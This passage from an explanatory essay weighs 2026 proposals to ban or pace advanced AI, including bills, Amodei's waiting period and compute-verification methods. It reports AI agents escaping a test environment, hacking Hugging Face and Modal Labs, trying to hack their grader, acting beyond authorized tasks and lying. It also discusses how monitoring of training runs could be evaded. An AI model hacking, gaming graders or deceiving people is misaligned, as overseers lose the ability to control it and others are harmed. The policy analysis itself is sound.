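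Barnett's objection also depended on the evidence. He agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the arguments for expecting one abstract and detached from the behaviour of real systems. Models now work as agents, and some have misbehaved seriously. Roytburg reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of models could take over the entire internet. The hack is the kind of evidence Barnett said was missing, but it is still far from showing that extinction is imminent.

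### A temporary ban might not end

Barnett pointed out that moratoriums on technology tend either to end quickly, as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 did, or to become indefinite bans. The moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 led to the treaty of 1963 against testing above ground, and restrictions on human cloning have no obvious end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear power moratorium, which became part of a complete phase-out. Regulators can have much the same effect without a formal ban by making approval so hard to get that companies stop building. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date.

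He gave two reasons why an AI ban might last. First, if a model could hide its intentions even under close examination, no test could strictly prove it safe, and a law that demanded proof might keep it off the market for decades. Second, because of the overhang, each extra year might make the jump at the end of the ban larger, giving governments more reason to postpone lifting it. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, could also keep the ban going after the safety concerns had eased.

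Some supporters willingly accept a long ban. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) that a long pause is needed because humanity is "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than people. Someone who agrees will want the ban to last until humanity is prepared.

Manheim took Barnett's warning more seriously. He was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe a policy would survive once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. He also thought most people who are pessimistic about AI would accept evidence that a specific system was safe. If he is right, a ban could end without strict proof. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for ending their treaty also do not require proof, but they include wide agreement among experts, which might never come.

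A law's wording determines whether a measure ends by default. Hawley's testing programme would eventually end unless Congress voted to keep it, while the data centre moratorium would continue until Congress voted to end it.

A short, fixed-term ban would create a different problem, which Brookings called the "What Next?" problem. As the proposed six-month moratorium ran out, some people would demand an extension, others would want to lift it completely, and others would propose new rules. Meanwhile, companies could not sensibly plan their hiring, research or products. No government imposed the moratorium, so the prediction is untested, but it is plausible because six months is probably too short to settle whether the next project is safe.

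### The benefits people would lose

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, condemned Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill on September 3, 2026, the day they announced it. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific discoveries, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, called these benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks "speculative". He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He said a ban would give China an advantage without removing the danger.

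Brookings made a similar case in 2023, citing drug development, diagnosis, weather forecasting, education and access to legal services, along with benefits nobody could foresee. Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that Trump told the UN he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution.

Supporters reply that people would keep much of this. Neither Casar's bill nor the draft treaty would stop all AI, and Casar said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. People would lose whatever the next general-purpose models would have added. Castro doesn't estimate that loss, which may be very large.

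Even if advanced AI would bring large benefits, a ban could still do more good than harm. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year and that a ban delayed it by one year. About eight billion people are alive, so the ban would on average save more lives than the delay lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Anyone who thinks a ban would reduce a 10% risk of extinction even slightly will therefore favour it. Castro's case depends much more on his other two claims, that the risks are speculative and that a ban would not reduce them.

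A very long ban could do more harm than good because a world without advanced AI has its own dangers. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. Without AI, he put the chance of extinction or severe decline within a century at more than 50%, mainly because of engineered pandemics and social decay. These figures are one writer's guesses. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other risks, and he did not conclude that development should go as fast as possible.

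A ban could also harm safety research. Belrose argued that researchers learn to control AI by testing ideas on capable models, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4 or weaker models, and she expected the field to slide back into untested theory. She thought alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was going well because developers had already taught chatbots to be helpful and mostly harmless. Critics answered that a model might behave well towards people with power over it while keeping different goals.

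A ban on new training today would leave researchers better off than Belrose feared, because they could study agents that have already deceived people and broken out of tests. But they might lose access to those agents under S. 5493, which bans possession of systems that can deceive humans.

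## The case for slowing and gating releases instead of banning them

Many people at AI companies want neither a ban nor development at full speed. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

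The letter's signers wanted the means to slow down but left open when anyone should use them. The letter resembles in that respect the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher proposed in 2025, but many signers do not want a halt. Dean Ball, a signer quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wrote that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". That rate is a slowdown only if progress would otherwise become even faster as AI takes over more of AI research.

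OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but thought the world might need to pace AI only "at some point in the future", according to its statement in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Less than two months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the time had come to do so.

### Why slow down now and not in 2023

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on July 21, a week before the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Sanders and Casar appear to have cited the same incident to support their ban.

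Amodei (2026) drew a different conclusion from it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September. He described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he argued that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could have been catastrophic. He fears a takeover of the internet by a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which he thought could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents.

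The incident gave supporters of a slowdown a real case to cite, whereas in 2023 they had relied mostly on theory. But a law that forbade only external deployment would not have prevented it, because the agents broke out of OpenAI's own test environment.

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of it. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, written by staff of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes one test of AI's ability to do AI research. Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent similar amounts of time, five to seven days, on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. The test covered only one project and two people, and the article says such data cannot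 tell us when AI research will be fully automated.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show these behaviors, so researchers could learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

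This is close to Belrose's argument that safety researchers need capable models to study, except that Amodei now uses it to argue for slowing down. A weakness of the argument is that next year's models will be more informative than this year's, so the same reasoning could always justify waiting a little longer before slowing down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not. He is confident because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He also thinks a careful company at the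 front can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees. He works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and he thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei and Lifland agree about most of the dangers but differ over how hard the alignment problem is, which no experiment has settled.

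### The plan, element by element

The September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. He was presumably thinking of antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

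The November essay turned this into an outline for a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block models.

| Element | What the law would require | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Nothing by itself |
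| Outside testing | Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models | Nothing by itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check that safety practices are adequate and work as described | Nothing by itself |
| Power to block | The government may stop a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process | External deployment, internal deployment and training |
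| Waiting period | For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody uses a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models | One kind of internal deployment |
| Pacing | Models that reach certain capability thresholds need matching improvements in safety and security | Training and deployment of models without them |

The first three elements mainly produce information, which the government would need in order to use its power to block releases. An on-site evaluator could also notice if a company broke the waiting period.

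This plan would be stricter than Hawley's bill because the government could block a model that failed its tests and could also restrict internal use. It is milder than S. 5493, which requires approval in advance. As Amodei words it, a model could apparently go ahead unless officials stopped it, so a slow or understaffed agency would let more models through under his plan than under the Sanders bill.

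Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. Officials could at least measure compute, whereas deciding if safety has improved enough to match a new capability requires judgment.

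The most original part of the outline is the waiting period after each large gain in capability, which would slow recursive self-improvement. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient, and he does not object to this. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. AI cannot do this yet, but Amodei thinks it may soon be able to, and that no company should allow it.

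Amodei's rule is the reverse of a ban on external deployment. During the wait, the company could sell the model to the public, unless the government had blocked it, but could not use it in the research that he considers most dangerous.

### How much time the wait would buy

A 60-day wait would delay AI progress by more than 60 days, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and he generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

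Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period for new models would delay superintelligence. They estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted for itself. The delay is this short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

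The mathematician Olle Häggström made a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed for the sake of argument that dangerous capabilities are six generations of Anthropic's models away. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during the waits. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

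The published estimates of delay all come from one forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right. But even without that forecasting model, a wait of two or three months between generations probably won't provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or the government would have to block some AI models.

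### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies at the end of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting.

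The accord is not legally binding, as Kanchwala explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The companies promised internal and external checks of their frontier systems, overseen by their boards. As reported, these promises do not commit a company to delay or withhold a model that fails. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord may matter mainly as a draft for stronger rules, since the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

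### What the companies did in autumn 2026

OpenAI held back a finished model before the accord was signed or Congress had passed anything. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, and expected the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of company standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and whether it reported its actions truthfully (details in Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

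This is good evidence that a company will sometimes cancel a launch for safety reasons when no law requires it. However, OpenAI cancelled only the external deployment. The blogger Bill Davis (2026), summarizing the Journal's report, wrote that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for further research. Customers also soon got a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in "AI #195" that month.

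Anthropic went further. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the measures that Amodei announced on November 30:

- a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for the next generation of models
- no general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse
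- a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in research to improve future ones
- a move of more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had moved already

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he adds that these companies are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

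Lifland thinks the training delay will matter much less than the waiting period. In his model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January should benefit from their work.

None of this amounted to an industry-wide slowdown. On the weekend of Amodei's first essay, the head of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in publicly supporting him, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, 2026). Yet OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record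 on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it ("How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?").

OpenAI said in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Individual launches slipped, and one large training run had still not started by early December, but the best available models kept improving. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic also makes a general slowdown hard to believe.

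### Regulatory capture and self-regulation

Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping regulation to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because if every American frontier company has to wait, none can overtake the others by rushing. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A small company would also find mandatory tests and resident evaluators harder to afford.

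However, parts of the plan are not what a company seeking protection would normally ask for. The waiting period would hold back whichever company had just built the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly a floor, so that states could pass stricter ones. Obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws without passing a federal one.

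Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not think the industry should police itself, especially not under the leading company. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch, which went ahead in November. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

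Casar makes a similar objection, that no other industry sets its own rules. Both objections are strong against Anthropic's voluntary measures. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days but has adopted a 14-day wait, which he calls an experiment that may get longer. The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors.

Karpf's objections are weaker against the November outline, which he had not seen when he wrote. The outline would make the evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model without the company's agreement. Amodei and Casar both want a law, but they disagree about whether it should start by stopping the most advanced work.

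Until Congress acts, pacing depends mostly on the companies. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require them to pace development with little preparation, but a reply on its blog objected that no existing law allows this. In June, however, the administration used the export controls that Miotti describes to take Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. It is much less clear whether the same controls could make a company wait before using a new model in its own research.

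## Whether violations could be defined and detected

Under either a ban on advanced AI or a waiting period like Amodei's, companies need to know which systems the law covers before they build or use one, and officials need a way to detect violations.

### Outcomes, traits and compute

Legislators can define a forbidden system by what it could achieve, the traits it displays or the compute used to train it. S. 5493 uses all three. It defines superintelligence by outcome, as any system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity. Better training methods cannot make this definition obsolete, because it describes the danger itself, but it is hard to apply. Someone would have to list the tasks and decide whether translating a contract counts as much as running a company. Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. A developer might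 learn that a system met the definition only after building it, which the sponsors would consider too late.

Hawley's S. 2938 has a similar definition, based on long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. Its vagueness does little harm because the bill only calls for officials to study such systems. Under S. 5493, a vague definition could send someone to prison for 20 years, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

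S. 5493 also bans systems with certain listed traits, which should be easier to test for. The objection in Reason is that these traits describe AI already in use. For some of them, the public evidence supports this:

| Trait | Do current systems have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Partly. METR attributes most of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic to AI, but Amodei says no model can yet build its successor without people |
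| Getting around restrictions and hacking into computers | Yes. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face |
| Deceiving humans | Yes. Companies still cannot reliably stop their models from lying |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Depends on how much help counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Depends on whether an agent that rewrites its own instructions or tools counts |

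The research trait is the most open to argument. Schlangen, who wrote the *Reason* article, thinks it is debatable whether doubling the speed of research "greatly" accelerates it, but notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. A defence lawyer could answer that the bill refers to "the process" of AI research and that no model handles all of it. That defence is harder to make because the sponsors have said that current models can automate research.

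Hacking and deception leave less room for doubt, so the objection is largely correct. As written, S. 5493 would outlaw today's frontier models as well as their successors. Casar may still be right that it would not pause all AI, since many specialised systems have none of these traits. The bill's breadth would make violations easy to find, but prosecutors would have to choose among companies that were all breaking the law, and a company that wanted to obey could not tell how much it had to change. The bill also bans any system that displays a listed trait, whereas the sponsors' section-by-section summary, according to Stan, treats self-modification as a warning sign.

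Drafters could define a trait more narrowly by tying it to a score on a named test. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had submitted the same model it was using. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. They expect basic versions soon but doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. They also warn that the science of testing models is still young.

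A test may give reliable scores without measuring the right danger, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues acknowledge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Hawley's bill offers a slower way to find out whether it does. According to the copy of the bill's text on Congress.wiki, officials would run independent assessments and blind evaluations, then use the data to inform later standards. Legislators could base their definitions on those results, but the models would stay legal in the meantime.

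A compute threshold leaves much less to argue about, though drafters still have to decide which operations count. For example, if one model writes text that another trains on, the law could count or ignore the computation used to write it. The threshold is also only a rough guide to danger. Scher and Thiergart chose compute limits as their example partly because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a rule about safety itself.

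A numerical limit can be easier to check than a list of features, as the federal assault weapons ban of 1994 shows. The law banned certain guns by name and others by their military-style features, and it limited new magazines to ten rounds. Manufacturers removed features such as bayonet mounts and kept selling similar rifles, whereas anyone could count the rounds in a magazine. A compute limit is also numerical, but its meaning changes over time as better algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same compute.

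### Detecting a large training run

Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, mostly consider the hardest case, in which the cheater is a government with a government's money and secrecy. A company has much less protection when its own government wants to enforce a ban, because officials can subpoena its records, compare its chip purchases with its electricity bills and question its staff. Most of these methods should therefore work better for an American law covering American companies than for a treaty with China.

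| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, with inspectors counting chips | How many declared chips there are, and where | Ready if inspectors can enter |
| Location checks by the chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs new or modified chips with better security |
| Satellite images | That a large site exists | Ready, but only as supporting evidence |
| Power meters and other sensors inside a site | Roughly how much computing the site has done | Needs research and new equipment |
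| Workload records, with sample re-runs | Which jobs the chips did | Needs research and data centres that both sides trust |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | One version perhaps within two years; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Potentially any violation | Ready, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |

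Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centres, because hidden buildings may be difficult to find and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. In the simplest kind of registry, a country declares its chips, and inspectors visit to count them and install cameras that would show any being removed. This only covers chips the inspectors know about, so a Chinese registry would miss smuggled chips unless their owners came forward.

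Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the location. The owner does not have to admit inspectors or reveal the exact site, which may make the method easier for governments to accept. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Manufacturers would need to protect the keys better before a government had much reason to trust location reports from a rival's chips.

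Satellite images are good for finding very large sites, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods, because a photograph of a building does not show what its computers are doing. Smaller sites are also harder to pick out. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a group that might secretly join a larger training run. At 700 watts each, 5,000 H100s draw 3.5 megawatts before cooling, far below the 20 megawatts in the data centre bill. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the site could reach the 10²⁵ operations in S. 5493 in about 58 days. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as a 100,000-chip data centre, though slower links between them would waste some of the capacity.

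Inspectors inside a building could also limit how fast data moves in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. During training, the chips repeatedly exchange gradients, the lists of corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one uncompressed list at two bytes per number takes up 200 gigabytes, while a word of text takes up a few bytes. A suitable limit would therefore let each group answer users' questions but stop the groups from training a large model together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code. Better methods of training over slow connections would make the limit less effective.

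A more ambitious method is to check workload records. The operator logs every job, and an inspector repeats a sample of them on computers both sides trust. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Power meters help catch unlogged jobs because they indicate how much total computing the site has done.

Small gaps in these records could matter under a strict limit. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors cannot explain 10% of those hours, the chips could have performed about 10²⁴ operations in the unexplained 720,000, at the same speed as before. MIRI's draft treaty sets its ceiling at that level. Under a limit of 10²⁶, a 10% gap would have to last about eight years to hide one forbidden run. A higher limit is therefore easier to verify, but it allows more dangerous models.

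Operators might also submit false records, and nobody has yet built and stress-tested a complete system for catching them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a government tried to disguise the training. They favour flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which are secure processors attached to AI chips. A FlexHEG can save snapshots of its chip's memory and control which other chips that chip communicates with. It could sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Some versions would fit existing chips, so governments would not have to replace all their hardware.

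The least technical evidence of a violation would come from people who know about it and report it. Suppose 100 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only ten people know, the chance falls to about 18%. The real chance might be far lower, because a government could recruit loyal staff and threaten their families.

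AI companies have less control over their employees, some of whom already want a ban and might well report violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create*, names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who publicly supported S. 5493.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people, any one of which could verify compliance alone if fully developed. But a capable state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of their mechanisms need years of research, yet they think countries could verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon. These judgments are compatible because inspectors with enough access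 can do much of what the missing technology would do. Governments unwilling to let rivals into their data centres would therefore have to wait for that technology.

Brookings' doubts about detection are therefore too pessimistic for large training runs, but closer to the truth for the use of finished models.

### Why running a model is harder to check

Running a finished model, known as inference, takes far less equipment than training one. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes and fits in the memory of three H100s. Requests to the model are also separate, so machines in different places can handle them.

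Whether the work is legal depends on which model the chips are running. A permitted chatbot and a forbidden research agent may use the chips similarly, so an inspector who sees a chip generating text learns little about which one it is running. The limit on data traffic does not help either, because its purpose is to let inference continue.

According to Scher and Thiergart, checking how people use a model requires knowing about every copy of it. They suggest strong security to keep the parameters from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre. This could work for a model that one company controls, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

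Detection also depends on the scale of use. A public launch is hard to miss, and mass deployment takes thousands of chips, so the methods that Baker and colleagues describe could detect it. A few copies helping researchers inside a company would be much harder to spot. S. 5493 also forbids possession, and a model stored unused needs no AI chips, so officials would depend almost entirely on searches, audits and informants to find it.

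Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and a program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into running the model on these tasks, which is inference. A data centre permitted only to run models might therefore be helping to train one.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss a more speculative remedy, in which developers would train AI systems to refuse any work that violated an agreement. Governments would need this check more as AI systems became more capable, but it would also become less dependable. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably feasible for current models after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

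### How compute thresholds erode

A compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms become more efficient. Ho and colleagues, in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the 10²⁵ line in S. 5493 after about 15 months, below MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ after about 31 months, and to about 5 × 10²³ after three years.

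The cluster that inspectors have to find would shrink too. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ operations today would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. Three years later, 100 chips could do the equivalent run in less than five months, even if chips had not improved. Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. If efficiency keeps rising, governments would have to monitor smaller users too or accept that they would miss some dangerous runs.

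This result depends heavily on the growth rate. At the threefold annual improvement that MIRI's draft assumes, the requirement would fall 27-fold in three years, to about 3.7 × 10²⁴, still above the draft's ceiling. An average rate is also a poor guide to any particular capability, and some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones.

There is already evidence that compute thresholds are becoming less effective. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The definition of an advanced system in Hawley's bill would therefore have missed them about a year after he introduced it, though they may have exceeded the lower threshold in S. 5493. Kaplan added that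 public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high, so officials would need company records rather than outside estimates.

Supporters of a ban can reply that better training methods come from research, so a ban on research would slow the erosion. If restrictions reduced the improvement from sixfold to twofold a year, the same model would still need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations after three years, just above the line in S. 5493. Kaplan's statement partly supports this reply, because he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on compute would therefore make it harder to find the methods that undermine the limit, although it would not remove methods that researchers already know.

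Governments could also keep lowering the threshold. To match a sixfold annual improvement, they would have to halve it about every four and a half months. An expert agency might manage that, but Hawley's bill requires Congress to approve any change, and Congress almost certainly could not act that often. Each reduction would also bring more universities and small companies under the law, including some with no intention of building anything dangerous.

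### What would deter a company

A ban can work even if inspectors miss some violations. A company that cares only about money will comply if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the law. If a secret model would earn $1 billion and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to be more than $5 billion.

By this standard, Hawley's minimum fine of $1 million a day looks small. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an online summary of the bill, says the fine gives the measure "real enforcement teeth", which is probably true for a small developer. But a company whose forbidden model made a profit of $10 million a day could pay the minimum and keep $9 million, even if detection were certain. A court could impose a larger fine, and the company might also lose customers, but the minimum alone would not deter a large firm.

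The corporate death penalty in S. 5493 would give companies a stronger reason to comply. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1% chance of dissolution is an expected loss of $5 billion. According to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the penalties would also cover anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the law, so officials could act before a dangerous model was finished. Prison terms would give executives a personal reason to obey, even if their shareholders would gain from cheating.

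A severe penalty deters people only if they expect the government to impose it. Officials might hesitate to dissolve a company that runs software for hospitals, banks and the armed forces, and executives would know this. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, which favours better detection over longer sentences. Combining several imperfect methods can improve detection. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. However, a company might weaken all three at once by keeping a project secret from its own staff.

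Penalties may not deter a company or government that believes superintelligence would give it decisive power, because the expected gain could exceed any penalty and a successful violator might expect to escape punishment altogether. Officials would have to discover the work and stop it before it succeeded, so the speed of enforcement would matter more than the size of the fine.

Unclear definitions would also make the ban hardest on the developers that most wanted to comply. A cautious company might abandon legal work because it could not tell whether a model had a forbidden trait, while a reckless one might gamble that prosecutors could not prove its model had one.

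### Leakage through foreign and open-weight models

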